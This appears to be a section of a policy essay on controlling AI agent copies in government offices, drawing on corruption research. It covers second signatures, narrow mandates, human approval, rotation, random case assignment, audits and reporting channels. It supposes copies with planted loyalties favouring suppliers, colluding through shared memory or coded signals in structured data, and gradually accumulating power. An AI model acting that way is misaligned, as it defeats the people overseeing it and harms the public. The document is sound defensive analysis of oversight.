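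Paired officials who disagreed saw each other's choices and could then chat for a minute, and in those chats arguments about profit crowded out concern for others. In *Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment*, Bühren, Li and colleagues (2015) also found more corruption in groups than among individuals, in both roles. In *Do two bribe less than one?*, Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019) put the second person on the briber's side and found no effect in a single round, but smaller bribes when the game was repeated. These games involved small sums, so they are a poor reason to abolish second signatures, but they suggest that a second official may not help if the two can talk and both gain from the deal.

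A second signature from the same model adds little, because the second copy has most of the first one's blind spots. With the error correlation used earlier for copies of one model, it would stop only about three in ten of the bad bids that the first copy passed. It could do even worse if it reads the first copy's reasons. Reid and colleagues call this conformity bias: agents reinforce each other's errors instead of judging independently, and their agreement looks like confirmation. An office can make the second copy decide before it sees the first one's answer, but the two would still share most of their blind spots.

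Separation of duties assigns the steps of a transaction to different parties, so that one orders the goods, another confirms that they have arrived, and a third pays. This can work even with copies of one model if each step adds new information. For example, an employee who counts 40 chairs in the storeroom when the invoice lists 60 will stop the payment, however convincing the invoice looks to a copy. But if a copy confirms the delivery by reading the supplier's paperwork, the extra step adds delay without adding protection.

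### Narrow mandates

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, contains some of the most detailed official advice on agents. It recommends giving each agent only the tools and data that its task requires. It also recommends access controls over instructions in a prompt, since an agent may ignore or lose track of an instruction but can't use a tool it hasn't been given. Each agent should also have its own identity, tied to a person or department, and no more authority than the person it works for.

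In one of IMDA's case studies, the Hong Kong company Terminal 3 gives an agent a narrow mandate to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director sets which records the agent may use and the most it may pay out in total. The agent sees reference codes instead of identity numbers, salaries and bank details, and the hardware blocks any action outside the agent's limits.

A purchasing office could hide suppliers' names from the copy that scores their bids. A copy with a planted loyalty to one company would then find it harder to favour that company, although product details or writing style might reveal the bidder's identity. The office could also stop the copy from changing the scoring criteria or choosing which suppliers to invite.

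Narrow mandates are easier to enforce on software than on people, who can borrow a colleague's key. They protect well against a sudden seizure of power but poorly against slow gains, because a copy can prefer automated services while staying within its mandate. They also keep useful information from the copies, so one that sees a single invoice at a time can't notice that a supplier has billed twice.

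### Decisions that people keep

IMDA advises organisations to require human approval for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions. Dayos, another company in its case studies, sorted computer support requests by how much harm a mistake would do, whether the mistake could be undone and whether a person could realistically review the agent's work. Its agent handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, on its own, and a reviewer checks a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, an engineer must approve the agent's proposal. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which includes changes to security and permissions. By the same reasoning, people should decide whom to appoint and which posts to abolish, because the effects can last for decades.

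Approval can easily become a formality, though. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) studied 608 Indonesian villages that were building roads with public money. Officials had to explain their spending to an open village meeting, which had to approve the account before they received the next instalment. Usually only 30 to 50 of about 2,500 adults came, and most belonged to the village elite. On average, about 24% of the reported spending was missing from the finished road.

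Olken had invitations handed out in some villages, which raised attendance by about 40% but did not measurably reduce the total loss. The invitations reduced missing wages, perhaps because villagers wanted to be paid. Materials made up about three quarters of the cost, and missing spending on them did not change. People who approve an agent's work may likewise have little to gain from checking it, and they often depend on the agent's own account. Reed and colleagues point out that a model's explanation of its decision can be plausible without being true.

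Reviewers also have limited time. A reviewer with six hours a day can spend six minutes on each of 60 decisions, but only 36 seconds on each of 600. IMDA suggests tracking how quickly people respond and how often they override the agent, since fast responses and few overrides may be signs of rubber-stamping. But few overrides could also mean that the agent makes few mistakes. An office can test whether reviewers are reading the files by planting 20 faulty ones a month among the real ones. A reviewer who catches 16 is reading them, and one who catches four probably isn't.

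Approval may also come too late, since a copy that cuts 200 applicants to ten has made most of the decision before anyone chooses among them. X0PA, a recruitment software company in IMDA's case studies, keeps human checkpoints at both the shortlist and the final selection. Staff could also read 20 rejected applications chosen at random. If one in ten rejections were wrong, they would have about an 88% chance of finding at least one mistake.

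### Rotation and limited memory

In 1998 the German federal government issued a directive to rotate staff in posts exposed to corruption. *Staff Rotation* (Abbink, 1999) tested the idea with a game in which a firm could offer an official up to nine talers, the game's currency. The official could then make a normal decision or one that helped the firm and harmed everyone else. If the official accepted a bribe, there was a 0.3% chance that both players would lose all their earnings.

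In one bribery experiment, some pairs stayed together for 30 rounds, while other players got a random partner each round. With changing partners, the average offer fell from 2.93 talers to 1.65 (44%), and bad decisions caused by bribery fell by two thirds. *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany* (Bühren, 2020) found that officials were less likely to return a favour to a stranger. *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle* (Fisar, Krčál and colleagues, 2020) found that rotation didn't change the share of firms offering bribes, but that officials accepted fewer of them.

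Rotation reduces bribery in these experiments because bribery depends on trust, and strangers trust each other less. But a supplier can repeat whatever worked on the old copy with a fresh copy of the same model, so the office would have to rotate in a person or a different model. Rotating people requires more training and broader skills, while rotating models mainly requires testing each replacement.

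Deleting a copy's memory between cases breaks up arrangements that depend on that memory, such as a note that a certain colleague overlooks late paperwork. But it does not change tendencies in the weights, and it also erases useful facts, such as which suppliers deliver late. An office can keep those facts in a record that staff can read and correct.

Spaces where many agents can write need tighter limits, because copies can find partners there and treat earlier entries as precedent. IMDA recommends limiting shared memory and having agents exchange structured data instead of free text. Copies could still hide a signal in structured data, but they would need a shared code. A form with five fields and four options in each, for example, allows 1,024 messages. By default, the drug company MSD confines agents built into outside suppliers' software to that software. These limits also prevent useful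 cooperation, such as combining two halves of a calculation.

### Random assignment of cases

If officials can't choose their cases, a corrupt official and a client have trouble finding each other. Madagascar's customs rules require a computer system to assign import declarations to inspectors at random. In *Corruption in Customs*, Chalendard, Fernandes and colleagues (2023) looked for inspectors and brokers who were paired more often than random assignment would predict. The declarations that deviated from random assignment carried a higher risk of tax evasion, yet inspectors cleared them faster and were less likely to call them fraudulent. The scheme cost about 3% of all taxes collected, and a few inspectors and brokers accounted for most of the loss.

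To see how such a check works, suppose ten inspectors share the work and one broker files 60 declarations. Each inspector should get about six, and the chance that a particular inspector gets 15 or more is about one in 1,500.

When a third party took over case assignment in Madagascar, people found a new way to manipulate it. VoxDev's *Corruption in Customs* concludes that officials can capture technical fixes too. The program that assigns cases therefore needs its own protection, and no copy should be able to change it or see its next assignment in advance.

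Randomly assigning cases among copies of one model achieves little, because the copies share the same tendencies. Random assignment is far more useful if some cases go to people. Suppose a purchasing office receives 5,000 bids a year and a simple program sends a random fifth of them to human scorers. If a copy meant to favour a supplier in ten bids, the chance that none of those ten reached a person would be only about 11%.

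The random split also lets the office compare people and copies fairly, because the two groups of bids should differ only by chance. If people score 1,000 bids and copies score 4,000, a gap of five percentage points in how often each recommends automated services would be fairly easy to detect. This is one of the few internal rules that can expose a gradual bias shared by the copies. At an hour per bid, the human scoring would take 1,000 hours a year, or about 60% of one full-time job.

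### Outside audit

Olken's main experiment tested audits. Before construction began, some villages learned that government auditors would certainly inspect their road, when the usual chance was about 4%. After the roads were built, Olken's own engineers dug samples from each one to estimate how much material it contained, and checked local prices and wages. The promise of an audit reduced missing spending by about eight percentage points, and Olken calculated that the audits were worth their cost.

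Almost 20% of the money still went missing in the audited villages. The auditors mostly found faults in procedure, which would not prove theft. Officials also gave more project jobs to their relatives, which suggests they replaced some of the theft with favouritism. This matters for power accumulation because an audit that checks only money may shift the gains to appointments, which often last longer.

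Audits deterred village officials partly because auditors read out their findings at a public meeting. A copy may not care about embarrassment, but the head of the office that uses it probably does. Audits can also find and correct copies' errors even if they deter no one. The auditors need evidence that the copies did not write, much as Olken's engineers relied on soil and gravel instead of receipts. They could inspect the delivered goods, interview rejected applicants or ask a losing bidder for a working demonstration. Such checks are slow, and Reed and colleagues argue that retrospective supervision manages risk poorly once AI acts autonomously. These checks are better suited to gradual gains than to a payment that nobody can reverse.

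### Ways to report other agents

People behave more honestly when somebody can report them. *The behavioural foundations of international anti-bribery laws* (Alysandratos, Barr and colleagues, 2026) describes a bribery experiment with 2,506 people in nine countries. Bribery fell substantially when a monitor was present, because people expected the monitor to expose it.

How reports are collected can matter a great deal. Olken also gave villagers anonymous comment forms before the meetings. The forms had little effect on average, but they reduced missing spending when schools handed them out. When the village government helped distribute them, the elite could give them to its own supporters.

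A reporting channel for agents should therefore bypass the agents and managers it might expose. Agents should be able to submit reports but not read each other's, because otherwise copies could use the channel as another message board. A channel might have helped the agents in the Hugging Face attack that saw no way to raise the alarm, but copies that shared the offender's aim would still not use it to report the offender.

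The main drawback of having copies report misconduct is false alarms. Suppose copies process 10,000 files a month, ten of which involve real misconduct. If they report seven of those ten and 1% of the other files, staff will have to examine about 107 reports to find seven real cases. Copies in conflict could also use accusations against each other, so a report should start a human review and not automatically cut off the accused agent, unless the possible harm is both serious and immediate.

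### What official frameworks ask for

IMDA's framework covers many of these measures and lists collusion among the risks of using several agents. According to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* (2026), compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. Most of the framework's advice concerns what one organisation can do with its own agents.

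*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government in August 2026, deals directly with agents that cross organisational boundaries. It divides deployments into three tiers:

- **Singular governance:** one organisation controls every agent and can change any of them.
- **Federated governance:** several organisations share a system under agreed rules, and none can control the whole.
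- **Open environments:** agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority.

Each of the five offices can govern its own copies, but no single office can govern a pattern across all five. Putting one ministry in charge would solve that problem but compromise the auditor's independence. The offices would do better with a federated agreement to disclose which models they use, report incidents to each other and let an independent body compare their decisions.

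The European Union's AI Act classifies recruitment systems as high-risk. Developers must design such systems so that people can oversee them and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. The Act's list of high-risk uses does not include purchasing, budgeting or auditing, so recruitment is the only one of the five offices that it clearly covers. For some uses of biometric identification, two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, and they must do so separately, which is important given how Schikora's pairs behaved.

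An April 2025 memorandum from the US Office of Management and Budget required federal agencies to test high-impact AI before using it, monitor it afterwards and provide suitable human oversight. Neither the memorandum nor the EU AI Act requires an auditor to use a different model from the purchasing office.

### The five offices redesigned

The hypothetical government could combine these rules as follows, with the auditor's copy running on another developer's model.

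| Office | What its copy may do | What people and simple programs do |
|---|---|---|
| Budget office | Draft allocations | Officials decide on cuts to posts and track the total since the first year |
| Purchasing office | Score bids without seeing suppliers' names | A program sends a fifth of bids to human scorers, and staff confirm deliveries |
| Recruitment office | Check applications against published requirements | Staff sample the rejected applications, approve shortlists and make appointments |
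| Auditor | Flag suspicious accounts | A program draws extra accounts at random, and staff inspect goods and interview people |
| Regulator | Summarise test results | Experts run some tests themselves and decide whether to approve the software |

The running total in the budget office is easy to keep and would be particularly useful. Suppose any total shift above 10% needed the minister's explicit decision. A copy that moved 3% of the remaining staff money each year, as in the earlier example, would trigger the rule in the fourth year, when the shift reached 11.5%. Most of the experienced staff might still be there to advise on the decision.

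The comparison between people and copies could still fail. The human scorers might start pasting bids into a chatbot that runs on the same model, and the comparison would lose its value without anyone noticing. The office would need to ban this and occasionally watch people work. Even honest scorers might share the copies' preference for automated services, and the comparison would then show no gap.

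A developer's update could also change all the copies of a model at once, after the offices had tested the old version. IMDA recommends a formal review of such changes. An office could keep the old version running on some cases until it had compared the two, but that would cost more and might be impossible if the developer withdrew the old version.

The pressure to relax these rules would be greatest in an emergency. A minister facing a flood or a financial crisis may let copies order supplies and hire staff without the usual approvals, and the offices may find the faster system hard to give up afterwards. IMDA advises that systems refuse an action by default when nobody is available to approve it, but in a flood that could delay urgent help. A better rule would allow a short list of emergency actions, cap the spending and end the extra access automatically after a fixed number of days, unless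 people outside the office voted to renew it.
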